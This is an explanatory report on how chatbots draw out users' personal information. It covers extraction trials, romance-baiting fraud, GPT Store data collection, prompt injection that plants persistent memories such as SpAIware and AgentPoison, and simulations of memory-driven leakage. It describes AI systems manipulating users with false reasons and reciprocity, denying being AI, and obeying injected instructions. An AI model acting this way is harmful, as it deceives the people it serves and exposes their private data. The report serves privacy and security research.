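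A person can remember every word of a conversation and still underestimate how much new information they gave. The volunteers were judging how much was *new* to the interviewer, so their estimates depended on what they thought the interviewer already knew. Someone who confirms a detail that the other party seems to have may not count it as a disclosure. A chatbot with persistent memory often does have such details and starts from them. May and Granhag note that interviewers learned more when they presented known information before an open-ended question than when they asked the question alone. An assistant does much the same when it mentions last week's night shifts and asks how things are going, even if its designers only wanted it to seem attentive.

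Most of these experiments involved a single interview. In *Gathering human intelligence via repeated interviewing* (2017), Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman interviewed 66 students three times each. Over the three interviews, the Scharff technique again obtained more new information than direct questions. Again, the students interviewed this way underestimated how much they had revealed, but this time the difference was not statistically significant. The group may have been too small to detect it, or people may keep better track of what they have said when they know that another interview could follow. Either way, the evidence that people lose track is weaker for repeated conversations, which matter most here.

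Other results suggest that interviewers can hide what they want to know without obtaining more information. In *Eliciting information from small cells of sources*, Granhag, Oleszkiewicz and Kleinman gave 180 people information in groups of three and then interviewed them one at a time. Interviewers obtained equal amounts of information with the two techniques. The policing magazine Blue Line summarises a study in which officers trained in the technique concealed their interests better than untrained officers but gathered no more information about the attack. Sources were equally willing to talk again to either group.

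Luke (2020), in *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique*, combined the experiments and concluded that the technique obtains more new information and leads people to underestimate how much they revealed. Luke also called for measures closer to practical outcomes. Volunteers who memorise a story about a fictional attack have nothing personal to lose, but they know from the start that the interviewer wants information. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a landlord has real secrets and doesn't expect to be questioned for them. A friendly manner might therefore meet less resistance, and the person might not keep track of what they reveal.

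### Why simulated conversations can't settle it

Instead of recruiting people for months, researchers can have AI agents talk to each other, run many such conversations cheaply, and log when each fact comes out. But what an agent reveals can depend as much on its software as on the conversation. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, examined 485 scenarios in which agents passed along protected information while cooperating on a task. Leakage varied 150-fold depending on the software framework alone.

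Agents also lack most of what makes timing important for people, such as fear of embarrassment, boredom in the second week, or coming home upset one evening and wanting to talk. If an agent reveals a fact in its first few messages, that may be only because its instructions gave it no reason to wait. Simulations are better suited to testing what a chatbot asks and what it keeps in memory.

### Which part of "gradual" has support

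Reciprocity has the best support in studies of chatbots. Lee and colleagues and Park and colleagues both kept the questions the same and varied what the chatbot disclosed, and in Lee's study the effect lasted for weeks. But reciprocity doesn't have to be slow, since a chatbot can disclose something personal in its first message. Friendly, indirect questioning has good support in studies of human interviewers, and it is the most likely reason people don't notice how much they have said. On repetition, Fleming and colleagues found a modest gain from one extra request. The evidence on making questions gradually more intimate is mixed, so it gives little support to the belief that mild questions prepare people for intrusive ones.

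None of these experiments gave two groups the same chatbot and the same questions, one group in a single sitting and the other over several weeks, and then compared how many facts each group disclosed. Until one does, the case for asking slowly rests more on finding good moments to ask than on making people more willing to answer. The woman on the night shift had a separate reason for each answer, and on the first evening most of the questions would not have been tied to a task. Spreading them out gave the chatbot more occasions to ask when she had a reason to answer, though it may not have made her any more willing to answer a particular question.

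## How much does a chatbot built to extract information obtain?

Several researchers have built chatbots to collect personal information, as a dishonest operator might, and tested them on people who didn't know the purpose. These experiments provide direct evidence about chatbots that deliberately draw out information, although none lasted longer than a week. The largest is the randomised trial by Zhan and colleagues.

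### One conversation each for 502 people

Zhan and colleagues made twelve chatbots by giving each of three freely available models four different sets of instructions. The models were Mistral 7B and the small and large versions of Llama 3. The *benign* chatbots had only default instructions for holding a conversation. The *direct* chatbots asked openly for personal information. The *useful-first* chatbots, which the paper calls "user-benefits", dealt with the user's request before asking for personal information. The *reciprocal* chatbots did the same, and also sympathised, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

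The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, and earned $4 for about 20 minutes, including a questionnaire. Each person talked to one chatbot, assigned at random, about any subject they liked. They knew only that the study was about their experience of using it. Afterwards the researchers explained the real purpose and let them withdraw their data. Software then searched the conversations for 103 kinds of personal information and counted what it found.

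The benign chatbot obtained almost no personal information. The direct and useful-first chatbots obtained the most and did not differ significantly from each other. The reciprocal chatbot obtained significantly less than those two but significantly more than the benign one.

The direct and useful-first chatbots may have done equally well because they often behaved alike. In 54% of its conversations, the direct chatbot dealt with the user's request before asking for anything, although nobody had told it to.

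Participants most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. They revealed health conditions and income less often, perhaps because they held these back or because the chatbots asked about them less. Some also gave details about friends and relatives.

Ordinary chatbots can still obtain personal information, despite the benign chatbot's near-zero result in the trial. Zhan and colleagues cite earlier research on real ChatGPT conversations in which users shared medical records and payslips. Those users had problems to solve, while many people in the trial were probably just making conversation for 20 minutes. The trial therefore measures how much more people disclose in a fairly idle chat when the chatbot is instructed to extract information.

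The large Llama model obtained significantly more personal information than either of the small models. Mistral usually asked for personal information in the first two or three exchanges, then just answered the user. The large Llama kept asking, sometimes with several questions in one message. One participant replied, "Those are a lot of questions, one at a time maybe?" People who used the large Llama were more likely to say that it asked for too much, but they didn't rate it as a greater risk to their privacy.

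### Why "most effective" depends on the measure

The paper calls the reciprocal approach the most effective, based on how people felt about the conversation and how truthful they were. But of the three chatbots that asked for information, the reciprocal one obtained the fewest items.

Participants thought the direct and useful-first chatbots asked for too much. They considered these chatbots riskier for privacy than the other two, and their questions less relevant and less justified. People expressed discomfort in 34% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the useful-first one. One participant felt they were "being interrogated". Another, who wanted help changing jobs, expected questions about skills, but the chatbot asked for a name and an age.

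Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, although a few people found its stories about others inauthentic, and one told it that an AI had no need for the information. Its ratings for trust and for the relevance and justification of its questions did not differ significantly from the benign chatbot's, yet it asked for personal information about as often as the direct and useful-first chatbots did. People probably reacted differently to it because of its manner and because its questions followed from what they had just said.

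The direct chatbot would work better for an operator who wants to collect many ages and job titles from a single conversation with each user. An operator who wants people to come back every evening has more reason to choose the reciprocal chatbot, because users who feel interrogated are likely to leave. But this is a guess. Each person in the trial had only one conversation, so the trial can't show whether the reciprocal chatbot would have obtained more information than the direct one after a week or a month.

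### False answers as a defence

Many people who felt a chatbot asked for too much information gave it false or incomplete answers. Users of the direct and useful-first chatbots were significantly more likely to report doing this. Some admitted it to the chatbot, such as the participant who gave a first name and added that it was "fictitious for safety reasons". More often, people were vague, giving an age range or saying they came from a small city.

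Zhan and colleagues checked people's claims about their own honesty against details Prolific already held. They randomly sampled 70 people who admitted giving false information and 70 who said their information was real. Of those who admitted lying, 41 had given details the researchers could check, and 40 of them had lied. Of those who said they were truthful, 20 had given details that could be checked, and 17 of them had told the truth. Of the 40 people with confirmed false answers, 16 had talked to the direct chatbot, 17 to the useful-first one, four to the reciprocal one and three to the benign one.

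These numbers are not rates of lying. Users of the benign chatbot revealed so little that there was hardly anything to check. Prolific's records also cover only basic facts such as age, gender, country and employment status, so they can't be used to check whether people were honest about their health or money. The paper doesn't report how many true facts each chatbot obtained, so the direct chatbot may still have collected more of them than the reciprocal one.

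Lying protects people only when they notice they have something to protect. Few people lied to the reciprocal chatbot, whose purpose was hardest to recognise, probably because its questions didn't seem intrusive. Lying can also keep users from getting the help they came for. The woman on the night shift could give a false name and lose nothing, but misstating her rent would spoil the letter to her landlord.

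### The web form and the figure of 12.5

Zhan and colleagues also compared the chatbots with a simpler method, a form. They offered it to another 50 people before a chat that never took place. It had 14 optional fields, such as age, income and religion, and an open question about anything else that might make the chat more personal. Only 12 people (24%) filled in any of it. Four of them gave false details, including all three who completed every field. The other eight gave answers that matched their records.

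By contrast, the paper reports that over 90% of people disclosed personal information to the chatbots that asked for it. This figure covers only two of the twelve chatbots, the useful-first and reciprocal versions of the large Llama model, which the researchers chose because they had been the most successful. Of the useful-first version's 40 users, 39 disclosed personal information, and users responded to 84% of its personal questions. For the reciprocal version, the figures were 40 of 43 users and 88% of questions.

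The answers were also much more detailed. One person answered the form's open question with "I like country music". A participant who asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice ended up describing how the couple met at 16, their wedding plans and a mother who opposed the marriage.

However, the comparison favours the chatbots. The form had a button to continue without giving any information, which the chatbots lacked. The form also came before people had received any help, whereas in a conversation people usually have to describe their problem to get advice. Some of the gap may therefore come from how easy the form was to skip. A better comparison would give people an equally obvious way to decline during the conversation.

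According to King's College London's press release on the trial, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), malicious chatbots could get users to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information. The release doesn't explain the calculation, and the figure doesn't appear in the text of the paper. The words "up to" suggest that it compares the most successful chatbot with the benign one. If so, the ratio is hard to interpret because the benign chatbot's count was tiny. A rise from 0.4 items to 5 gives the same ratio as a rise from 4 to 50. The trial is good evidence that chatbots with these instructions obtain more, but the multiple is little help in estimating how much a person would reveal.

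### Going after one kind of fact

The chatbots in that trial collected any personal information they could get, but an operator might want a particular kind, such as details of people's finances. *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could obtain a chosen type of information while helping with something else.

The participants were 84 adults in China, mostly university students. Each had nine short conversations with a chatbot about study, work and daily life, taking about 50 minutes in total. For some participants the chatbot sought one of six types of information, and for the rest it had no particular target. Some versions moved gradually from a harmless subject to a sensitive one. Others made wrong assumptions that a user would want to correct, mentioned what other people do, or gave false reasons for needing the information. One version adapted its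 approach to the user, and another picked an approach at random.

The researchers compared these with a *baseline* chatbot that also tried to obtain information and disguised its purpose, but didn't use the manipulative tactics. The experiment therefore measures what the tactics add to a chatbot already trying to extract information, not the difference between a malicious chatbot and an honest one.

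Chatbots with the tactics obtained at least one item of the type they wanted in 61.7% of conversations, compared with 20.2% for the baseline, which is the 205% increase in the paper's headline claim. But the paper reports a baseline of 32.7% when it compares the individual tactics, and doesn't explain the change. In that comparison, the adaptive version succeeded in 73.3% of conversations and the least successful version in 46.2%. The simple average of all six versions is about 57%, which would be an increase of roughly 75% over the second baseline. The tactics were more successful than either baseline, but it is unclear by how much.

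Two other figures are also hard to reconcile. The chatbot version that mentioned what other people do obtained at least one targeted item in 53.5% of conversations, but the paper reports an average of 0.31 targeted items for it. If both figures are per conversation, the average should be at least 0.535.

The results by type of information are more useful than the headline figure. The table gives the share of conversations in which Zhang and colleagues recorded each type.

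| Type of information | When the chatbot sought it | When the chatbot had no target |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle and behaviour | 98% | 89% |
| Tracking information | 66% | 19% |
| Finances | 60% | 18% |
| Health | 55% | 20% |
| Social and economic background | 53% | 42% |
| Authenticating information, such as ID numbers | 44% | 0% |

People talked about their lifestyle in most conversations, so having the chatbot seek this information made little difference. Seeking information about health and finances roughly tripled the share of conversations in which people disclosed it. People gave authenticating information only when the chatbot sought it, and then in almost half of the conversations. This would be alarming if the answers were real, but the researchers deliberately didn't check them, to protect the participants' anonymity. A made-up ID number would therefore have counted as a success,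 although people said at the end that they had used genuine information.

Two of the conversations show what people would and wouldn't disclose. A student who wanted help with revision gave a phone number after the chatbot offered to set up reminders. Someone organising files for work refused to give a password because company policy forbade it, and the chatbot went back to helping with the files. The policy applied to anyone who asked, so the second user didn't need to work out whether the chatbot was honest. A fixed rule works well for passwords, which are easy to recognise.

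According to the paper, users rated the manipulative chatbot as more trustworthy, but the adaptive version scored significantly higher than the baseline on trust, ease of use and satisfaction only when it had no particular target. When it sought a specific type of information, its trust and satisfaction scores did not differ significantly from the baseline's. Some users said the questions seemed necessary for good advice. One found it hard to refuse a chatbot that seemed so enthusiastic. Others complained that the chatbots went off topic.

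The researchers concluded from such ratings and comments that people had not noticed the manipulation. But the experiment was too small to rule out that the tactics reduced trust in the chatbot. The researchers tested seven versions of the chatbot, each with and without a target, so an even split would put only six people in each group. The most forthcoming participant disclosed about eight times as much as the least forthcoming, so one or two talkative people could easily shift the result for a group of six.

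Zhang and colleagues also report that the attack worked equally well with each of three models, but those models only planned what the chatbot should do. GPT-4o wrote all the replies that participants read, so the experiment doesn't show that a smaller model could hold such a conversation by itself.

### A week with a false friend

Nine conversations in 50 minutes are still closer to one long sitting than to a relationship. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) followed people for seven days, but measured trust and compliance rather than disclosure. It studied *romance-baiting*, a fraud in which someone builds a romance or friendship by text message over weeks or months, then persuades the victim to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could build the relationship.

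Thirty-two people, mostly from a university community, joined the main study, and 22 finished it. They agreed to text each of two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day, believing both were human. One was a member of the university's staff with six hours of training. The other was a program running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with delays and typing mistakes to make it seem human. Both followed a plan based on real fraudsters' playbooks, but the researchers kept the conversations platonic.

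At the end of the week, participants trusted the program more than the person overall (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, and was not statistically significant for reliability or on a separate scale of trust in online communication. Participants sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the program, and one described it as "almost addictive".

On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The program succeeded with 46% of people (about ten) and the human partner with 18% (about four). However, the program recommended a productivity app and the person recommended a puzzle app, each with a different reason. With so few people, a preference for one kind of app could account for part of the gap. The staff members also lacked the months of practice a professional fraudster has, so the result doesn't show that a model is better than a real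 fraudster.

A few participants suspected that their partner was an AI, but most of them accepted its denials. In separate tests, three commercial models playing the same character never admitted to being AI, however the researchers asked. When participants learned at the end that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so most people had probably noticed something odd during the week and trusted the program anyway, although Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight.

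This result doesn't carry over directly to companion apps, whose users know that they are talking to software. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people revealed more to a chatbot, and found it more supportive, when they believed it was a person. This is consistent with the effect of the human label in Kleinert and colleagues' studies. Gressel's program may therefore have earned more trust in a week than an openly artificial companion would. Gressel's study also doesn't show how much people told the program about themselves.

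### How fraud groups use models

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside fraud operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims forced to do the work. From late 2024, they also asked about AI, and all 34 people interviewed from then on said their operation used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies from the chat history. Some groups were testing ways for one worker to use a model to talk to several scam victims at once.

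None of the interviewees described an operation in which a model built the whole relationship by itself. They said forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models. That could change, since about 87% of the staff in one division of around 300 people worked on finding victims and gaining their trust, mostly by writing text messages. The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivors and personal contacts, so the interviews can't show how common any of these practices is across the industry.

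One survivor said that in their first few conversations, the workers had to find out the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and experience of investing. The team then decided whether that person was worth pursuing. These fraudsters collected basic facts early, rather than after months of building trust, and used the time afterwards to prepare the victim for the request for money.

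People in Zhan and colleagues' chatbot trial mostly revealed their age, hobbies, country and job. A fraud group can use even these facts to choose its victims and decide how to approach them.

### What changes over months

The trials covered a few minutes or days of contact, and their results can't simply be scaled up to a relationship of several months. Multiplying the facts a chatbot obtains in one conversation by the number of conversations would count some facts, such as the person's age, more than once. The facts it hasn't yet learned may be harder to obtain because they are more private, or easier because the person has come to trust the chatbot. Zhan and colleagues list the single session as a limitation of their trial and call for longer studies.

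Payment makes the results harder to interpret because it could have raised or lowered the amount people disclosed. Participants on Prolific had completed at least 500 earlier tasks, so they were used to answering questions for money, and they may have trusted the university behind the study. Payment also gave them a reason to continue when they felt interrogated, which probably helped the direct chatbot most. Zhan and colleagues excluded 30 people who had hardly interacted with their chatbot. If some of them had kept quiet because they didn't want to share anything, excluding them made the chatbots look more successful. But paid participants may have had no serious problem to discuss, whereas someone who turns to a companion app after a divorce has much more to tell.

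Zhan and colleagues' totals also give a hobby the same weight as a diagnosis, so a chatbot that collects five hobbies scores higher than one that learns about a single serious illness. The totals don't show whether the facts together identify someone. The researchers had permission to publish anonymised conversations but decided not to. They could remove names and addresses, but not the combinations of dates and jobs that might let a determined reader identify the person.

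The models in all three studies are now old. Newer ones might obtain more, since the large Llama obtained more than its smaller version and Mistral stopped following its instructions after a few exchanges. They might also be more likely to refuse such instructions. We can't tell from the existing trials which effect would be larger.

Nobody seems to have repeated the disclosure trials with models from 2026, although several newer studies come close. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) analyses 18,648 conversations in which one model tried to defraud another, so it doesn't measure human disclosure. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to a manipulative chatbot that ran mainly on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but the study measured changes in their beliefs rather than what they disclosed. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment over several sessions on whether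 a chatbot's memory leads people to share more intimate details, among other effects. Its chatbots differed in their access to personal information, but they weren't built to extract it. Kaneko and colleagues ran a longer pilot, with about 30 sessions for each of eight people, but it also used an ordinary assistant.

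## How can an outsider turn a trusted chatbot against its user?

The researchers behind those trials ran their own chatbots, so they could both write the instructions and read the answers. An outsider working through another company's chatbot needs separate ways to influence what it asks or remembers and to get the answers out. The need to get the answers out limits the harm that many of these attacks can do.

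### Chatbots published by strangers

Character.AI hosts more than 10 million user-created characters, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). A creator has to supply only a name and a greeting, but can add a longer description to steer the character more closely. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found that the platform screens these entries with a basic keyword filter for slurs, profanity and similar language. The filter works unevenly, and the researchers found and reported a chatbot whose description called it a "pedophile".

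A keyword filter could hardly catch instructions to draw out personal information, because a friendly question about someone's job contains no forbidden word. The model itself may refuse such instructions, as all the models in Zhan and colleagues' trial did when plainly told to ask users for personal information. But the researchers got round these refusals with written instructions alone, which also seemed to work on OpenAI's platform. Publishing such a chatbot therefore takes little technical skill.

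According to OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT*, the builder of a GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT) can't see what users tell it. To collect their answers, a dishonest builder has to make the GPT send them to an outside service, or persuade the user to continue on another website.

GPTs can connect to outside services through what OpenAI calls *Actions*. The builder lists the information the service accepts, such as a city or an email address. The model then picks matching details out of the conversation and sends them. In *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026) found Actions in only 8,192 of the 343,122 GPTs in their 2024 data. They could analyse 5,286 of these, which had a total of 44,102 fields for information.

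About 35% of the fields could carry sensitive or identifying data, though thousands of these were only for a web address or the user's language. But a third of the sensitive fields were open-ended and could take in a whole message or conversation, and the researchers found that full conversations did reach the builders. A builder with such a field doesn't have to decide in advance which facts to collect. Only 15% of the GPTs had a privacy policy that covered everything they could send. Another 38% had no working policy, or one that mentioned none of the data.

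*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024) reports that 9.1% of GPTs had Actions that collected passwords or other credentials, which OpenAI prohibits. This presumably means 9.1% of the GPTs with Actions, since so few GPTs have any. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) reports that 29% of Actions collected more sensitive data than they needed, and that most of those Actions belonged to lesser-known services.

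Collecting users' messages doesn't prove that a builder is dishonest. Carrillo and colleagues describe one builder who collected users' original messages and added a request to blank out any names, apparently expecting ChatGPT or the platform to do it, but neither did. A careless builder can end up with the same data as a malicious one, and their GPTs may look identical from outside.

### What the GPT Store's checks missed

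OpenAI has used automated systems, human reviewers and user reports to find GPTs that break its rules. To find those that these checks missed, *GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) followed the GPT Store for eight months in 2024 and collected 755,297 GPTs. A language model scored their names, descriptions and suggested opening messages, and two researchers checked the ones it flagged. They agreed that 2,051 GPTs, less than 0.3% of those collected, broke the rules.

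Only 50 of these were classed as privacy violations. Their descriptions often included words such as "find" and "scrape", which suggests that many offered to collect information about other people. The researchers reported 1,804 GPTs to OpenAI in September 2024, and 1,316 had disappeared two weeks later. Five builders published new rule-breaking GPTs after OpenAI removed their earlier ones.

We can learn little about elicitation from the low count, because the researchers couldn't read the system prompts. A budgeting assistant with a bland description and secret instructions to learn about the user's family would have looked harmless to them, as it would to the woman on the night shift.

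The researchers uncovered some hidden purposes by checking the links GPTs displayed. They found 446 that linked to malicious websites, many of them *phishing* sites, which imitate honest services to get people's details. Some of these GPTs posed as new trading platforms and had passed OpenAI's review. These were real chatbots on a trusted platform, but the study did not count victims.

A user might notice being sent to another website, but an Action is harder to spot. A GPT's introduction page showed whether its tools were switched on, but not what information they collected.

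The store these studies describe is now closing. People with personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs, and OpenAI plans to retire the existing ones. The standard retirement date for Enterprise workspaces is 11 December 2026. The company is moving creators to plugins, which also combine instructions with connected apps. The figures from 2024 can't be applied to plugins, but researchers will have to ask the same questions about them.

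### Instructions hidden in what a chatbot reads

An attacker can turn a chatbot against its user without publishing one of their own. They can use *prompt injection*, which means placing instructions in text that the chatbot will read. This works because a model can't reliably tell instructions from material it is only meant to read. If the woman on the night shift asks her chatbot to summarise an article about tenants' rights, a sentence in the article could change what the chatbot does next. The attacker needs no access to her account or to the operator's systems, and a comment under an honest article might be enough.

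Without persistent memory, the effect of a malicious instruction would normally end with the session. In 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack that used memory to last longer, described in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on the blog Embrace The Red. ChatGPT's Mac app read a web page that contained instructions, followed them and saved a new memory. Even after the user left the page, that memory made the app send everything the user typed, and every reply, to an outside server. The user could see no sign of this in the conversation.

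Rehberger had warned OpenAI about this way of sending data out in April 2023. OpenAI introduced a partial fix that December, but only for the web version. In May 2024, Rehberger reported that web pages could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security one. It fixed the Mac app in September 2024, after Rehberger sent in the full demonstration. The fix blocked the outgoing channel, but web pages and documents could still plant memories.

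The planted memory sent the attacker a copy of whatever the user chose to say, but it didn't make ChatGPT ask for more. An attacker could presumably have planted an instruction to ask personal questions in the same way. After the fix, though, the attacker would have had much more trouble collecting the answers.

Security companies have since found other weaknesses and, like Rehberger, shown them in demonstrations. Tenable's *HackedGPT* lists seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques, including ways to take private information from ChatGPT's memories of users. Researchers at Radware got past ChatGPT's protections, extracted user data and planted lasting instructions, according to SecurityWeek's *'ZombieAgent' Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*.

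### Why a planted memory is hard to catch

Many defences against prompt injection check one session at a time. But a chatbot may read harmful text on a web page in March and act on it in April. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check on a single exchange can't cover both the start and the end of such an attack. In March the chatbot hasn't done anything harmful yet, and by April the web page is no longer part of the conversation.

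The measured success rate of these attacks depends on which cases researchers count. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment called InjecMEM, in which the attacker had one interaction with the system. The attack worked in 76.6% of the cases where the software retrieved the planted memory, but in 35.6% of all cases. The lower figure is closer to the risk a user would face, though it comes from a test system and doesn't measure what real people would disclose.

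Storing a planted statement can also make it more convincing. In one set of tests that Lin and colleagues describe, some of the software's notes stated a claim more confidently than the user had. In another study, filters for suspicious content missed plain false statements, and distrusting outside sources more could also exclude useful information.

It may be better to label each memory with its source, so that the software can distinguish what the user said from what it read on a web page. The software has to keep the label when it summarises or merges its notes. OpenAI has taken a simpler precaution. Some app calls and connected content can now block ChatGPT from saving new memories, which covers part of the gap left by the 2024 fix.

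Removing a planted memory can also be difficult. Deleting the entry that the user sees may leave traces in summaries, search indexes or logs. Lin and colleagues describe a system called LinEra that also deletes every note the software generated from input containing the unwanted text. When the software summarised whole sessions, forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73% of its notes, compared with 3.8% when it summarised four messages at a time. A thorough clean-up could therefore erase most of what the chatbot remembers about a user, depending on how it takes notes.

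### Planted memories in real use

Businesses have already tried to plant memories in real people's assistants. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different attempts by 31 companies in links that circulated by email. Many of the links were behind buttons with labels such as "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, to summarise a page and also to remember the company as a good source.

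All 31 were legitimate businesses promoting themselves, and none used the requests to seek personal information. Microsoft counted attempts, whose success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, previously reported behaviour could no longer be reproduced.

Advertisers may have adopted the technique early because they don't need to get anything back from the chatbot. A company gains when an assistant recommends it, even if the company never sees the conversation. Someone who wanted personal information would still have to collect it, perhaps by having the assistant recommend a website that asks for it.

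This kind of attack leaves traces the user can find. The link shows its destination when the user hovers over it, the extra request appears in the conversation, and many assistants list their saved memories in the settings. Microsoft and Rehberger both recommend checking that list and deleting anything unfamiliar. This works less well as the list grows, because someone with a year of saved memories may not remember which ones came from their own remarks.

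### Stolen accounts and insiders

A thief who has the user's login doesn't need to draw out any information at first. OpenAI lets account holders read, export and delete their conversations, and someone signed in as the account holder could do the same. With the login of the woman on the night shift, the thief would immediately get a month of answers about her job, home and son. The thief could also tell the chatbot to remember something, and the software would probably treat the request as hers. She might notice a warning about an unfamiliar sign-in or a conversation she didn't start, but she might not notice anything if the thief only read and copied her conversations.

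Taking over a chatbot creator's account could affect many more people. Creators can edit a GPT after publishing it, so a GPT that people had used happily for a year could suddenly start asking different questions under the same name. A review at the time of publication wouldn't catch the change.

An insider is someone who works for the operator or has similar access. Depending on their permissions, they might be able to read stored conversations, rewrite the system prompt or add entries directly to the chatbot's memory. The closest parallel that Lin and colleagues discuss is AgentPoison, an experiment in which the attacker could write to the collection of text that the system consulted. Fewer than 0.1% of the entries were poisoned, yet the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time. The success rate might be quite different for an attack that makes a chatbot ask personal questions, but the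 experiment suggests that an insider wouldn't have to change much.

Users would see very few signs of tampering, since the questions would come from the real product and the changes could look like an ordinary update. Lin and colleagues propose that software check who is allowed to write each memory and record where it came from. That would help an operator trace the insider, unless the insider could also alter the record.

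## Can a chatbot draw out personal facts without anyone intending it?

An assistant with persistent memory can end up with more personal facts than one without it, even if nobody attacks it or tells it to collect them. The main evidence is the simulation by Kaneko and colleagues, in which the same simulated people talked to the same assistant with and without memory.

### How the simulation worked

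Kaneko and colleagues took 300 profiles from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Each profile had 24 attributes, including age, occupation, income, citizenship, health insurance and number of cars. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, played each person through 80 sessions. Each session had one everyday request and at most ten messages. Four other models served in turn as the assistant. Two were commercial, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, and two had openly available weights, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

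The assistant's model summarised every session for the record, but it could read earlier summaries only when memory was on. Each person made the same requests with memory on or off, so any difference in the record had to come from how the conversations went.

After every fifth session, the assistant's model read the whole record and guessed all 24 attributes. *Leakage* is the share it got right:

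$$\text{Leak}_c(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{a \in A} w_a \, \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}^{\,c}_{p,s,a} = y_{p,a}\right]$$

$c$ is the condition, such as memory on or off, and $s$ is the number of sessions so far. $N$ is the number of people (300), $p$ is one of them, and $a$ is one attribute from the set $A$ of 24. The true value is $y$ and the model's guess is $\hat{y}$. The term $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 when the guess is right and 0 when it is wrong or "undetermined". The weights $w_a$ add up to 1, and attributes that overlap with others get smaller weights, so a model that correctly guesses a household's income doesn't get full credit again for the person's own income. With equal weights, 12 correct guesses out of 24 would give a leakage of 50%.

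After 80 sessions, average leakage was 59.3% with memory and 53.3% without it. The gap was between five and eight percentage points for each of the four models. This gap is more informative than the leakage levels, because several attributes have only two possible values and a model would often guess those correctly. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, read the same records, leakage was 66.3% with memory and 58.5% without it.

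Memory increased leakage only later in the run. Conversations with memory were shorter and people typed fewer words, presumably because they had less to explain, so the record grew more slowly at first. With Qwen3.8-27B, leakage could be lower with memory for up to about half of the run. In a study of only 20 sessions, memory might have appeared to protect privacy.

### How a remark comes back

Suppose the woman on the night shift mentions her hours while asking about sleep, and the summary records them. Two weeks later she asks for ideas for cheap suppers. The assistant suggests dishes she can leave for her son before a night shift. She says that would help, as long as her mother, who stays over when she is at work, can reheat them. The next summary records that her mother stays over, and the assistant can use this in later advice, although it never asked who looks after the boy.

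The details are invented, but the simulated conversations followed the same pattern. The assistant's suggestion *presupposes* that the user works nights. The assistant never states this, but the advice only makes sense for someone who does. Kaneko and colleagues count a response as *mentioning* an attribute if it states a value for the user, asks the user to confirm one, or presupposes one. An open question, such as what someone does for a living, doesn't count.

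When the assistant asks a direct question, the user can see that it is asking for information and decide whether to answer. When a presupposition is part of useful advice, she is more likely to think about the advice, and improving it often means adding a detail. She may also let the presupposition pass. Kaneko and colleagues cite the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker on how listeners ordinarily don't correct a presupposition that is beside the point.

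The timing of the disclosures suggests that the assistant's replies led people to disclose more when memory was on. In the first session, when the memory was still empty, people stated a personal detail in 14.3% of their messages with memory on and 13.9% with it off. In later sessions, they did so in 21.2% of opening messages with memory on and 20.5% with it off, before the assistant had replied. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the rest of their messages in those sessions, the rates were 18.5% with memory on and 12.1% with it off. With memory on, 38.1% of the assistant's responses used a personal detail from an earlier session, and few of those details were wrong.

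Memory mostly led people to state facts they had already hinted at. For attributes they had hinted at, people stated the value for the first time in 1.5 of every 100 messages with memory, compared with 0.7 without. For attributes they had never hinted at, the rates were 0.6 and 0.5. With memory, the assistant asked open questions about the attributes in 10.7% of responses, compared with 14.2% without. Judging the two versions by how many personal questions they asked would therefore have wrongly identified the one without memory as the greater privacy risk.

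With memory on, people's reactions to a mention of a value affirmed it in 28% of cases, corrected it in 5%, and did neither in 66%. The value could enter the record even when they did neither. Some summaries included values that only the assistant had brought up, although the instructions called for recording only what the user had said.

This mechanism doesn't require users to feel remembered, a feeling that was associated with greater comfort about disclosure in the study of language students. Even users with no attachment to the assistant have a reason to correct or refine its advice.

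### Does the loop reinforce itself?

A mention might affect only the user's next message, or it might also add a new detail to the record, leading to another mention and another disclosure later. To find out which, Kaneko and colleagues continued the conversations for ten more sessions from session 40 while a separate model edited every response. The editor removed all mentions of one random group of attributes, removed only explicit statements and requests for confirmation for a second group, and left mentions of the third unchanged.

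The researchers first measured the effect of a single mention by removing mentions from individual responses and having the simulated user reply to both versions. From the results, they predicted that removing all mentions over ten sessions would prevent about 9 first disclosures per 1,000 attributes, if each mention affected only the user's next message.

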